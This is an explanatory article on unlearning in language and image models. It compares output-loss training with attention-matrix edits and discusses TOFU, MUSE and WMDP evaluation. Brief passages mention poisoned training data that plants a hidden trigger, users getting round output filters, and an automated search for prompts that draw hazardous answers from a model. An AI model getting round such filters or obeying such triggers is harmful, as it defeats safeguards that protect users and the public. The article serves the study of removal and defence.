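# Unlearning in generative models by output losses and by attention edits, and how each fails

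## What unlearning is and the parts of a model it changes

Machine unlearning removes chosen data or a chosen concept from a trained machine-learning model. The developer changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, instead of training a new model on cleaned data. For models that generate text or pictures, researchers mostly work in one of two ways. They train the model further with a loss (a measure of error that training reduces) computed on the model's predictions, or they change the attention layers, which carry information from the prompt into the result. A formula can sometimes supply the new attention weights without any training.

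The clearest reason for unlearning is to protect personal data. In *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) describe a language model trained on bank records that will state a customer's income, perhaps when a user asks about that customer by name or asks for anyone's income. They list the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's Consumer Privacy Act among the laws behind removal requests. In *A Survey on Generative Model Unlearning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) go further and read the GDPR as requiring models that can withhold parts of what they learned.

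With image models, the worry is more often copyright or explicit pictures. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty Space*, trace both problems to huge unfiltered training collections, and they test their method by removing the styles of Van Gogh and Monet. Those painters have long been out of copyright, so the test is a stand-in for removing the style of an artist whose work is still protected. Hazardous knowledge is another reason for unlearning. Liu and colleagues include dangerous information from web pages, and illegal or toxic output, among the things a developer may want to remove. A bank customer's income may appear in a single sentence of the training data, but a style or a body of dangerous knowledge is spread over thousands of items, and nobody has a full list of them.

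In principle, a developer could remove unwanted data completely by retraining the model without it, and many researchers treat such a retrained model as the standard of perfect removal. But retraining a large model is slow and expensive. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers have trained leading language models on tens of trillions of word pieces over more than 100 days. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million on final training runs in 2024, out of about $5 billion on computing for research and development. The $500 million is the relevant figure because a company retraining a model would not need to repeat the experiments behind it. That sum covers several models, but even a share of it would be far too much to spend on deleting one customer's income.

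Image models take less computation to train. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, put training for the strongest image models of that time at 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100 graphics chip. A company could afford that once, but *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) treats removal as a sequence of requests arriving one at a time, and retraining for each request would mean repeating the whole run.

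### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. Software picks one, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole sentence $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

$$p(x)=\prod_t p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

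Training adjusts the weights to make the tokens that came next in the training text more probable. If a sentence occurs often enough, the probability of each of its tokens can come close to one, and the model then reproduces the sentence word for word, which is called memorisation.

Nearly all large language models compute these probabilities with a transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. It turns each token into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the original version, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes every position separately. Each part adds its result to the vector it received. After the last layer, one more matrix and a softmax (a function that turns any list of scores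 into positive numbers summing to one) produce the next-token probabilities.

The attention part computes

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

An attention layer uses three learned matrices to turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token it may read, which gives one score per token. It divides the scores by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the length of a key, and applies a softmax to turn them into weights. The output is the weighted average of the values. For example, scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three tokens become weights of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent, so the first token's value contributes most. A token's key therefore helps determine how much it contributes to the output, and its value is the information it contributes. Vaswani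 and colleagues divided by $\sqrt d$ because they suspected that long vectors would otherwise give such large scores that the softmax's gradients would become very small and training would stall.

A text generator must not use later tokens when it processes the current one, so it sets their scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. Each layer runs several attention operations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had eight heads per layer.

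The feed-forward part multiplies each vector by a matrix that expands it from 512 to 2,048 numbers, sets any negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that reduces it back to 512. At these sizes, the feed-forward part holds about two thirds of a layer's matrix weights, so editing only attention leaves most of them unchanged.

### How a text-to-image model reads its prompt

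Most text-to-image models of the early 2020s, among them Stable Diffusion, which grew out of the work of Rombach and colleagues, are diffusion models. To train one, the developer takes a picture, mixes random noise into it and trains a network to predict the noise. To generate a picture, the process runs the other way: it starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the noise that the network predicts, and repeats this for tens or hundreds of steps until a picture remains. Rombach and colleagues moved the whole procedure from pixels to a compressed version of the picture, which made it much cheaper. Their training loss is

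$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y))\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $z_t$ is the noisy compressed picture at step $t$, $y$ is the prompt, $\tau$ is the text encoder that turns the prompt into one vector per token, and $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), Stable Diffusion's text encoder has about 123 million weights, and its denoising network, a convolutional U-Net, has about 860 million.

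The prompt enters the U-Net through cross-attention. The formula is the same as before, but the queries come from the picture and the keys and values come from the text:

$$Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\qquad K=W_K\,\tau(y),\qquad V=W_V\,\tau(y)$$

where $\varphi(z_t)$ stands for the picture features at that layer. Each location in the unfinished picture has its own query, and the matching keys determine how much of each word's value flows into that location. The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the key and value projections.

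The expressions for $K$ and $V$ don't include the noisy picture or the step number, so anyone with the text encoder and the two matrices can work out exactly what a cross-attention layer will receive for the word "horse", and how a change to the matrices would alter it, without generating a picture. The matrices are also small. Novello and Tonello count 19 million key and value weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5, roughly 2 per cent of the U-Net, and 340 million in the larger Stable Diffusion XL. Because the matrices are small and all the prompt's token vectors must pass through them, they are an obvious place to intervene.

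### Joint attention in newer image models

Many newer models have no separate cross-attention layers. In *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, the paper behind Stable Diffusion 3, Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) argued against feeding a fixed text representation into the network through cross-attention. They replaced the U-Net with a transformer that treats patches of the picture as tokens, as it does words. Text tokens and picture tokens keep separate weights, but each block joins the two sequences and runs a single attention operation over both. The prompt still influences the picture tokens, and the picture now also influences the text tokens.

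FLUX.1, from Black Forest Labs, takes this further. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that starts with double-stream blocks, which have separate weights for text and picture, then uses 38 single-stream blocks, which apply one set of weights to both, and finally discards the text tokens and decodes the rest. *RT-Lynx* (2026) reports 19 double-stream blocks and about 12 billion weights in total. Related designs are now common among open image models. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) lists Z-Image, Qwen-Image and Hunyuan-Image alongside FLUX.1. It also describes a separate family that generates a picture as a sequence of discrete tokens, much as a language model generates a sentence.

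A loss on outputs carries over to FLUX.1 fairly easily. The developer has to change the target, because the model predicts a velocity, the difference between noise and clean picture, instead of the noise alone. Attention edits are harder to transfer. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EraseAnything++* that neither kind of FLUX block contains a separate cross-attention layer, so methods that rewrite one cannot be applied directly. According to *SHIFT* (2026), FLUX also receives one pooled vector for the whole prompt, besides the vectors for single tokens, and an edit to the token keys and values does not change that pooled vector.

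An experiment on the successor model, FLUX.2, illustrates the difficulty, although it was about picture editing, not unlearning. In *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) gave the model a reference picture and an instruction that never named the property being tested. Partway through the computation, they copied the vectors of the text tokens into a new run with an empty prompt and no reference, so any resemblance to the reference must have come from those vectors. An AI judge found the reference's colour in 100 per cent of the colour tests and its style in 91.8 per cent of the style tests, but a person's exact identity in none of the identity tests. The text tokens had absorbed visual content, so the keys and values for "horse" in a later block of such a model may depend on more than the prompt. They can no longer be calculated exactly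 from the words alone, as they can in cross-attention.

### The two sets and the general objective

An unlearning method for any architecture starts from two sets of data. The forget set holds the examples, or the prompts naming a concept, whose influence the developer wants to remove. The retain set holds examples on which the model should behave as it did before. Feng and colleagues' formal definition for ordinary classifiers makes the retain set all the training data outside the forget set. That is impractical for a model trained on much of the web, and Liu and colleagues accept any data outside the forget set on which the model must maintain its performance. They also widen the forget set for generative models to cover an unwanted output and every prompt that might produce it, rather than a single question-answer pair.

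Most methods then use fine-tuning, which means continuing the training of a finished model on a small, chosen set of data. The usual objective has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the developer protects everything else. *Geometric-disentangelment Unlearning* (2025) gives this form for language models, and *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* finds the same two components in most unlearning methods, which differ mainly in how they define each loss. The notation varies. In *Adaptive-lambda Subtracted Importance Sampled Scores in Machine Unlearning for DDPMs and VAEs* (2025), which deals with image models, the objective is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}-\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$. There the forget loss is the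 ordinary training error on the forget set, and the minus sign means that training increases it.

The objective includes a retain loss because the model uses the same weights for every input. A training step that makes one sentence less probable also changes the probabilities of others, and without the retain loss the objective would not penalize harmful changes.

Suppose the model has memorised a ten-token sentence giving the bank customer's income, and assigns each token a probability of 0.95. The whole sentence then has a probability of about 0.6. The developer computes the training error on that sentence, $-\log p(x)$, and changes the weights to increase it, the reverse of normal training. Once each token's probability has fallen to 0.5, the sentence has a probability of about one in a thousand. In the basic version, any weight may change, whether in the attention or feed-forward layers,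 and the objective doesn't specify what the model should write instead. Feng and colleagues warn that this reversed training is unstable in large models and often goes too far.

For the attention edit, take an image model with cross-attention and the word "horse". Let $c_{\text{horse}}$ be the text encoder's vector for the word and $W^{o}$ the original value matrix of one layer, so that $W^{o}c_{\text{horse}}$ is what the layer passes to the picture. The developer picks a substitute, say "cow", and looks for a new matrix $W$ that sends "horse" to where "cow" used to go. In the formulation that Novello and Tonello give of an earlier method, Unified Concept Editing, $W$ minimises

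$$\lVert Wc_{\text{horse}}-W^{o}c_{\text{cow}}\rVert^2+\lambda_1\sum_{j}\lVert Wc_j-W^{o}c_j\rVert^2+\lambda_2\lVert W-W^{o}\rVert^2$$

The term with the horse and the cow is a forget loss, and the sum over words to keep, such as "dog" or "saddle", is a retain loss. The last term is a regulariser, which keeps the new matrix close to the old one. Since every term is a square, matrix algebra gives the best $W$ in one calculation, which the developer repeats for the key matrix and for the other cross-attention layers. A prompt for a horse in a field should now produce a cow. The rest of the U-Net is unchanged, including whatever weights give a horse its shape. Feng and colleagues object to defining removal this way because the model can still generate the concept under other prompts.

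## Deciding what must be removed and how removal will be measured

The bank customer whose income a language model has memorised may want one record gone, or she may want the model to reveal nothing about her finances. A developer can list the record but not everything that bears on her finances, because a model may infer her income from details such as her job title and address. Feng and colleagues call the first kind of target a point and the second a concept, and they define removal separately for each.

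For a forget set $\mathcal D_f$ of particular examples, they look for weights that minimise two quantities together:

$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal X}\Pr\big(f(\theta;x)\in\mathcal D_f\big),\; -\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal X_u}\mathbb{E}_{M\in\mathcal M}\,M\big(x,f(\theta;x)\big)\Big\}$$

Here $f(\theta;x)$ is the model's output for prompt $x$. The first quantity is the chance that this output is one of the forget examples, averaged over all prompts. The second is the output's average quality under a set of measures $\mathcal M$, negated because the developer wants quality to be high. This average covers only $\mathcal X_u$, the set of prompts whose chance of producing a forget example is at most a chosen threshold.

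For a concept $C_f$, the first quantity becomes the average of $\Pr(g(f(\theta;x);C_f)=1)$, where $g$ is an ideal discriminator that returns 1 whenever an output contains the concept. No such discriminator exists, and people often disagree about what it should return. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) point out in *Position* that a request to forget Stephen King could cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that researchers usually turn a request about a person or a book into one about samples by building a forget set of related texts. Whoever picks those texts therefore defines the concept, often without saying so.

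### The retrained reference

Both formulas concern what a model may output, and neither mentions a retrained model. The older standard does. Yoon and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal L(\Theta'),\,\mathcal L(\Theta_R)\big)\le\tau$$

where $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, $\Theta_R$ is a model trained from scratch without the forget set, and $\tau$ is a tolerance. Training involves chance, so $\mathcal L$ stands for the whole distribution of models that a procedure might produce. The distance can compare weights or behaviour.

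Feng and colleagues argue that retraining can't serve as the gold standard for large generative models because it costs too much and different training runs reach different solutions. They add that the remaining data may resemble the removed data closely enough for the retrained model to produce similar output.

When retraining the full model without the data is impractical, a developer can sometimes use a stand-in as the reference, such as a smaller model retrained without the data or a copy saved before the data arrived. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, retrained small language models several times and compared their losses on single facts. At the 90th percentile, two runs differed by 0.93 nats in the median model family and by 2.92 in the noisiest. (A nat is a unit of log-probability, and 0.93 nats is a factor of about 2.5 in probability.) An unlearned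 model should not have to match a reference more closely than a second retraining would, so the spread between runs is a natural value for the tolerance.

The serious objection to using a retrained model as the target is that the remaining data may resemble the removed data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes CommonCanvas, an image model that can draw Mickey Mouse even though its only training pictures of him were personal photographs in which he happened to appear. Yoon and colleagues accept such cases and reply that if the information remains in data the developer is allowed to use, a correctly unlearned model ought to produce it too. That seems right when a customer withdraws her records, but the retrained model is the wrong target for a film studio that wants its character never to appear.

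### The dispute over the word

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for methods that try to match a model retrained without the removed data. In their terms, making a sentence improbable is suppression, teaching a replacement answer is editing, and training the model to reply "I don't know" is refusal. They also exclude filters around an unchanged model and methods that scramble the model's internal vectors for a topic. By this definition, neither the reversed training on the customer's income nor the edit that turns a horse into a cow would count as unlearning.

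Their best argument is that a model can stop repeating its training data and still keep the abilities it learned from them. Suppose a company trains a model on mathematical solutions taken without permission from a competitor's model, and later has to remove them. If the model refuses to repeat the solutions, it passes a test for repetition but keeps the skill it gained from them. A model retrained without them would lack that skill unless other data supplied it. Such a test is even less useful for poisoned data. An attacker who plants examples to create a hidden trigger never meant the model to repeat them, so the test would find nothing.

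Bogen and colleagues use the word more loosely, for both removal and suppression, but insist that neither can replace the other. Suppression would probably not satisfy a law that requires the deletion of training data. Deletion doesn't control output, because a model retrained without one patient's records may still infer her illness from similar patients once a user supplies her details. They add that people can use harmless-looking output to do harm, and that removing one thing may damage another. In American copyright law the test is whether two works are "substantially similar" in expression, which no formula decides. A filter that blocks Spiderman must recognise him, so the system as a whole still holds information about him.

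One argument is that many purposes need only suppression. If the danger is that users will see private data or weapons instructions, a system that reliably withholds them is enough. Bogen and colleagues allow that suppression may satisfy some laws, depending for instance on whether only unusual, adversarial use would expose the content. Yoon and colleagues say it is often sufficient for controlling outputs. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) summarises a meeting of academic experts and data protection regulators. The experts agreed that, in mid-2025, most developers relied on filters and nobody was routinely retraining models or editing weights to meet removal requests. At least one expert objected that users can get round filters, and that what a model stores matters whatever it normally outputs.

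Both camps accept suppression as a legitimate aim, so they disagree less than the argument over the name suggests. The problem arises when a developer promises deletion but reports only that the model no longer answers some questions.

### TOFU and its two scores

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Because the authors don't exist, no model could have been trained on facts about them before. The researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then use an unlearning method to try to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. They compare the result with a reference, another copy of the original model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors. Training this reference takes far less computation than training a model from scratch.

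They compare the two models by a truth ratio, computed for each question $q$ in the forget set:

$$R=\frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}P(\hat a_i\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

The $\hat a_i$ are five wrong answers, and $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the right answer, used because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the original wording. The exponents correct for answer length. For example, one question is about the genre an author called Carmen Montenegro writes in. If a model gives "historical fiction" a corrected probability of 0.6 and the wrong genres an average of 0.1, the ratio is about 0.17, and the model evidently retains the fact. If it gives all of them 0.2, the ratio is 1.

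Forget quality is the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the unlearned and reference models' ratios. A high value means the test found no clear difference between the two models. Before any unlearning, with 20 authors to remove, Llama-2-7B scored about $2\times10^{-19}$. The p-value also depends on the number of questions. The smallest forget set has only 40, so a gap that would fail with 400 questions might pass there, and a pass is weak evidence that the two models are the same.

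Model utility combines nine scores: the probability of the right answer, the truth ratio (rescaled so that higher is better) and the word overlap between the model's answer and the right one, each measured on the remaining fictitious authors, on real authors and on general facts. Maini and colleagues take the harmonic mean, which drops sharply if any one score is close to zero. Eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.71 but a harmonic mean of 0.08. The three groups of questions are progressively less related to the material to be removed. In one of their experiments, scores fell less for the less related groups, with the largest drop on the fictitious authors and hardly any change on general facts.

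TOFU leaves out some of the hardest parts of real removal. It supplies exact forget and retain sets, which a company would have to find for itself, and its model learned the facts in a short fine-tuning run rather than from web data. Yoon and colleagues also note that several later studies used TOFU's questions but dropped the reference and counted any failure to reproduce an answer as success.

### MUSE

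In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) used two sets of real text, BBC news articles published after August 2023 and the Harry Potter books. They chose base models that had not seen the text, fine-tuned them on it, and trained a reference model on the retain set alone. For the books, the retain set is a fan encyclopedia about the same stories, so a method has to remove the novels but keep facts about them.

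MUSE: Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation for Language Models scores six properties of a model after unlearning. To test verbatim memory, it gives the model the opening of a passage and measures how far the continuation overlaps with the original, using ROUGE-L, which rewards long shared sequences of words. To test knowledge, it applies the same measure to the model's answers to questions about the text. The other four properties are privacy, performance on the retain set, the effect of larger forget sets and the effect of several removal requests in a row.

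The target for the two memory scores should be the reference model's scores, not zero. On the news articles, the original model scored 58.4 for verbatim memory and 63.9 for knowledge. The reference model had never seen those articles but still scored 20.8 and 33.1, because ordinary phrasing and good guesses produce some overlap. A method that reaches zero has moved away from the reference, and in these tests plain reversed training also scored zero on the retain questions. Lee and colleagues still treat lower as better on both scores, and Yoon and colleagues criticise that choice.

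The privacy score avoids this mistake. It starts from a membership inference attack, which tries to tell from a model's losses whether a text was in its training data. AUC summarises how well the attack separates the forget set from similar unseen text, with 0.5 meaning no better than chance:

$$\mathrm{PrivLeak}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}(\text{unlearned})-\mathrm{AUC}(\text{retrained})}{\mathrm{AUC}(\text{retrained})}$$

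The ideal score is zero, and the original news model scored −99.8 per cent. A large positive score is also a failure. If unlearning makes the customer's record far less probable than a record the model never saw, an observer can infer that someone removed it.

### WMDP and the limits of multiple choice

For hazardous knowledge, there is no definite set of documents to delete and no model retrained without them to compare against. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security for *The WMDP Benchmark*. To avoid publishing hazardous information, they asked about knowledge that is a precursor to it or close to it. They also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive. Two models scored about as well on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which is some evidence that the public questions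 are a good proxy for hazardous knowledge.

Each question has four options, and the model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D receives the highest score as the next token. Successful unlearning should bring accuracy close to the 25 per cent expected by chance. Low accuracy suggests that the model lacks the facts. Building a weapon takes more than facts, so high accuracy doesn't show that the model could help someone build one. To check what the model keeps, Li and colleagues use MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, which grades conversation.

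Under this scoring the model never has to write a sentence, so damage to its writing can go unnoticed. In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3 8B Instruct. On one hazardous question, models treated with two different methods both chose a wrong letter, which WMDP counts as success, but both wrote nonsense when allowed to answer freely. MMLU can miss the same damage on ordinary questions. Two methods with similar multiple-choice scores differed widely at following written instructions and solving arithmetic problems. Multiple choice also understated the effect of methods that teach refusal, because the scoring assigns a letter even to a model that might have declined to answer. Fan and colleagues therefore add free answers to the tests of both removal and retained ability, and use an entailment score to check whether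 an answer to a hazardous question still agrees with the original model's.

### Concept tests for image models

For images, real detectors replace the ideal discriminator $g$. A developer generates images from prompts that name the target and counts how many the detector flags. Feng and colleagues list NudeNet for nudity, a GIPHY model for celebrity faces, general object recognisers, large multimodal models and human judges.

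To measure retention, most researchers prompt the model with captions from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, often using 30,000 captions. CLIP score measures how well each picture matches its prompt. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures image quality by comparing the features of the generated pictures, taken as a set, with those of real ones, and a lower score is better.

Each measure misses some failures. A horse detector finds no horse in either a smear of noise or a good picture of a cow, so a broken model that produces only noise gets a perfect suppression score. If the developer tests only prompts containing "horse", the count doesn't show whether the model still generates horses for prompts like "a jockey at full gallop". FID is computed over a whole batch of images, so it may hardly change when a method ruins zebras along with horses.

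### Certifying removal without a retrained model

TOFU and MUSE have a reference model because researchers put the data into the model themselves. A company removing something from its pretraining data usually has no reference model and would like a test that works without one. To check how far that is possible, Yang and Yeung taught invented facts to nine models of at most 1.7 billion weights and trained matched reference models on only the facts to be kept. They produced 820 unlearned candidates across 45 combinations of model and random seed.

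The first criteria for successful removal were fixed limits, such as a loss of at most 0.5 nats on the kept facts. The retrained reference, which represents perfect removal, met all the limits in only 1 of the 45 cases. Even the original model, which had learned the kept facts, failed the 0.5-nat limit in 41 cases. Both models failed because meeting the limits depended on how hard the facts were to memorise.

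Comparing changes in loss worked better. They measured how far a candidate's loss had moved from the base model's, both on the facts to forget and on similar facts the model had never seen. They rejected any candidate whose loss, relative to the base model's, was still lower on the facts to forget. This test rejected the original model in all 45 cases and accepted the reference in 44. But passing means only that the test found no leftover knowledge. When they left a model's knowledge intact and subtracted 10 from the scores of the tokens in the forbidden answers, their full set of output tests, including a comparison with the reference, accepted it in 12 of 45 cases. Detecting this kind of suppression requires access to the weights or a little further training.

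Even a comparison with a reference can miss facts that a model retains. Candidates that matched the reference well on the wordings used in training still had a loss on new wordings of the forgotten facts that was 2.82 nats below the level for facts never learned, which makes the forgotten facts about 17 times as probable.

Another limit appears in TOFU, whose invented biographies share a style, so a model trained on 180 of them can partly predict the other 20. The reference model's loss on the removed authors was about 0.5 to 2 nats, against about 8 on unfamiliar questions, and the comparison test rejected every candidate. Without retraining, a developer can't generally know how much of a removed fact the remaining data reveal. The experiments used small models and artificial facts, but this problem should be worse with data from the open web, where facts repeat and imply one another.

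### A specification to write first

The choice of test depends on the promise, as Gray and Smith stress: a developer who must prevent word-for-word copying should test for copying, and one who must remove facts about a person should test for the facts in any wording. It helps to write the promise down before choosing a method, when no result is yet tempting anyone to adjust it. For a customer's records in a fine-tuned language model, and for a living artist's style in an image model, the specification might read:

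| Decision | Customer's records | Artist's style |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A listed set of records | Any picture that a named detector or panel assigns to the artist |
| Promise | The model behaves as if it had never trained on them | The style does not appear under the tested prompts |
| Reference | Several fine-tuning runs without the records | The original model, for everything except the style |
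| Test of removal | Truth ratio on new wordings, and a membership attack | Detector counts, with and without the artist's name in the prompt |
| Test of retention | Free answers about other customers and general tasks | Similar artists, everyday captions and image quality |
| Pass mark | Within the spread of the reference runs | The detector's error rate on other artists' work |

Before unlearning anything, the developer should run the removal tests on the original model and the reference. If the original passes a test or the reference fails it, that test needs changing.

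## Choosing what the objective measures and which weights change

Once the developer has a specification, they have to choose a method. "Output loss" describes where the developer measures the error, and "attention edit" describes which component changes. One method can therefore be both, although researchers often present them as alternatives.

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a well-known method for image models, uses a loss on the predicted noise. Its variant ESD-x trains only the cross-attention weights. *SACE* (2026) describes another variant, ESD-u, which uses the same loss but trains the self-attention and feed-forward parts instead. The weights that ESD-x trains also depend on the model. In *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026), ESD-x trains the query, key, value and output matrices of cross-attention in Stable Diffusion XL, about 546 million weights. On a version of FLUX.1, which has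 no separate cross-attention, it trains only key and value projections, about 1.08 billion weights, and excludes those applied to the text tokens in the double-stream blocks.

A developer can choose what the objective measures separately from which weights change, within two limits. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, finds how a small change in each weight would change the loss, and the developer can then update any subset of those weights. But a weight that acts only after the point of measurement has no effect on the loss, so a loss on the output of layer 7 can't train layer 8. And a closed-form edit needs an objective that is quadratic in the weights, such as the squared error in one matrix's output, so its objective can't measure the finished picture.

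The table below sorts some methods by what the objective measures and which weights change. Gradient ascent is the reversed training that made the bank customer's sentence improbable, and Unified Concept Editing (UCE) is the edit that turned a horse into a cow. Concept Ablation trains an image model so that its prediction for one concept matches its prediction for a broader one. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) overwrites a single fact in a language model. Forget-Me-Not and Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) both use losses on quantities inside the model.

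| What the objective measures | All weights | Attention weights | Feed-forward weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs | Gradient ascent | ESD-x, Concept Ablation | – |
| Attention maps | Forget-Me-Not (test version) | Forget-Me-Not | – |
| Outputs of the key and value projections | – | UCE | – |
| Hidden states | – | – | RMU, in three layers |
| The value stored for one fact | – | – | ROME, in one matrix |

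Some methods belong in two cells. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) describes Mass Concept Erasure (MACE) as a closed-form edit of cross-attention combined with small added modules trained to weaken the target's attention maps. Short descriptions often mix the two axes. In *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), ESD and Concept Ablation both train cross-attention weights with a loss on the model's predictions. But *EMMA* (2025) introduces ESD by the layers it modifies and Concept Ablation by its target output, which makes them sound like different kinds of method.

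### A loss on attention maps

The attention map of a word is the set of attention weights that all locations in the picture give to it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forget-Me-Not*, remove a concept by making its maps fade. For each training step they take a picture of the concept, add noise, and run the U-Net with a prompt that names the concept. They collect the maps from every cross-attention layer and reduce

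$$\mathcal L=\sum_{a\in A_t}\lVert a^{[n]}\rVert^2$$

where $A_t$ is the set of maps at noise step $t$, and $n$ marks the positions of the concept's tokens in the prompt. The U-Net still predicts the noise during this step, but the prediction plays no part in the loss. About 35 steps, or 30 seconds, are enough for a concept such as Elon Musk.

Attention weights sum to one, so any attention the target's tokens lose goes to other tokens in the prompt. The loss doesn't specify which tokens gain or what the picture should show instead. Sometimes the result is useful. Stable Diffusion drew nearly every James Bond as Daniel Craig, and after Zhang and colleagues weakened that association, other Bond actors appeared. The loss also has no retain term, so only the small number of steps and the choice of which weights to train protect the rest of the model.

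Zhang and colleagues tested that choice of weights by training twice with the same loss, once on the whole U-Net and once on cross-attention alone. Both versions could remove concepts, but training the whole U-Net tended to ruin the model's pictures in fewer steps, and for "broccoli" the model collapsed before the concept was removed. The evidence is sample pictures without failure rates, but the comparison is clean because little else changed. Even with cross-attention alone, they report that some concepts need their own training settings and that abstract ones are hard to remove.

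### A loss on hidden states

Hidden states are the vectors that pass from one layer of a transformer to the next. Li and colleagues published RMU together with the WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge, and its loss contains no word probabilities at all:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{x\in\mathcal D_f}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_t-c\,u\rVert^2\Big]+\alpha\,\mathbb E_{x\in\mathcal D_r}\Big[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_t-h_t^{o}\rVert^2\Big]$$

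Here $h_t$ is the hidden state of token $t$ after a chosen layer, and $h_t^{o}$ is the corresponding state in a frozen copy of the original model. The vector $u$ is a random unit vector with non-negative entries, fixed throughout training. The first term pushes the hidden state of every token in hazardous text towards the same vector, $c\,u$, while the second term keeps hidden states on harmless text close to their original values.

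Li and colleagues found that later layers have trouble processing the unusually large vectors this produces. Their first version steered hidden states in a direction meant to make them resemble a novice's. Further tests showed that the vectors' size mattered but not their direction, so they switched to a random direction.

Li and colleagues measured the loss at layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, and trained only the feed-forward weights of layers 5, 6 and 7. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent, close to chance, while accuracy on the broad MMLU exam fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 per cent. LLMU, an earlier method based on gradient ascent, left biology accuracy at 59.5 per cent and reduced the model's conversation score from 7.33 to 1.00.

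RMU did most of its damage in neighbouring subjects. Accuracy on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4 to 25.9 per cent, and on computer security from 65 to 45, but college biology lost only about five points. In a separate trial on law, Li and colleagues wanted to keep jurisprudence, but accuracy on it fell from 71.3 to 37.0 per cent. They used general encyclopaedia text as the retain set because texts too close to the forget set could teach the removed material again. General text, however, gives the model little guidance about which parts of virology to preserve.

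RMU sets a target for the model's hidden state on hazardous questions but not for its reply, so the reply can be gibberish. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, showed mathematically that the steering lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or meaningless answers. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for prompts that would draw out hazardous answers. The search succeeded against the original Yi-34B model within 50 steps, but the treated model still produced gibberish after 2,500. They tested only two questions, one from biology and one from computer security.

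RMU's effectiveness also depends on the layer, and Dang and colleagues found it less effective in middle and later layers. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of language-model unlearning, attribute this to vectors being larger in later layers, so that a fixed $c$ makes the target too small. Dang and colleagues' remedy, Adaptive RMU, sets the target's length in proportion to the original vector's. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes the random push itself because it disturbs features of the hidden state whether or not they carry the hazardous knowledge.

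### Measuring late and changing early

RMU measures its loss close to the weights it changes, but it doesn't have to. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) treats the layer where the loss acts and the layers that training updates as separate settings. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (Lee, Kim and Hwang, 2026) illustrates why someone might want to separate them, with an experiment on the text encoder of image models. Earlier studies had identified the encoder's first block as the source of visual attributes such as style.

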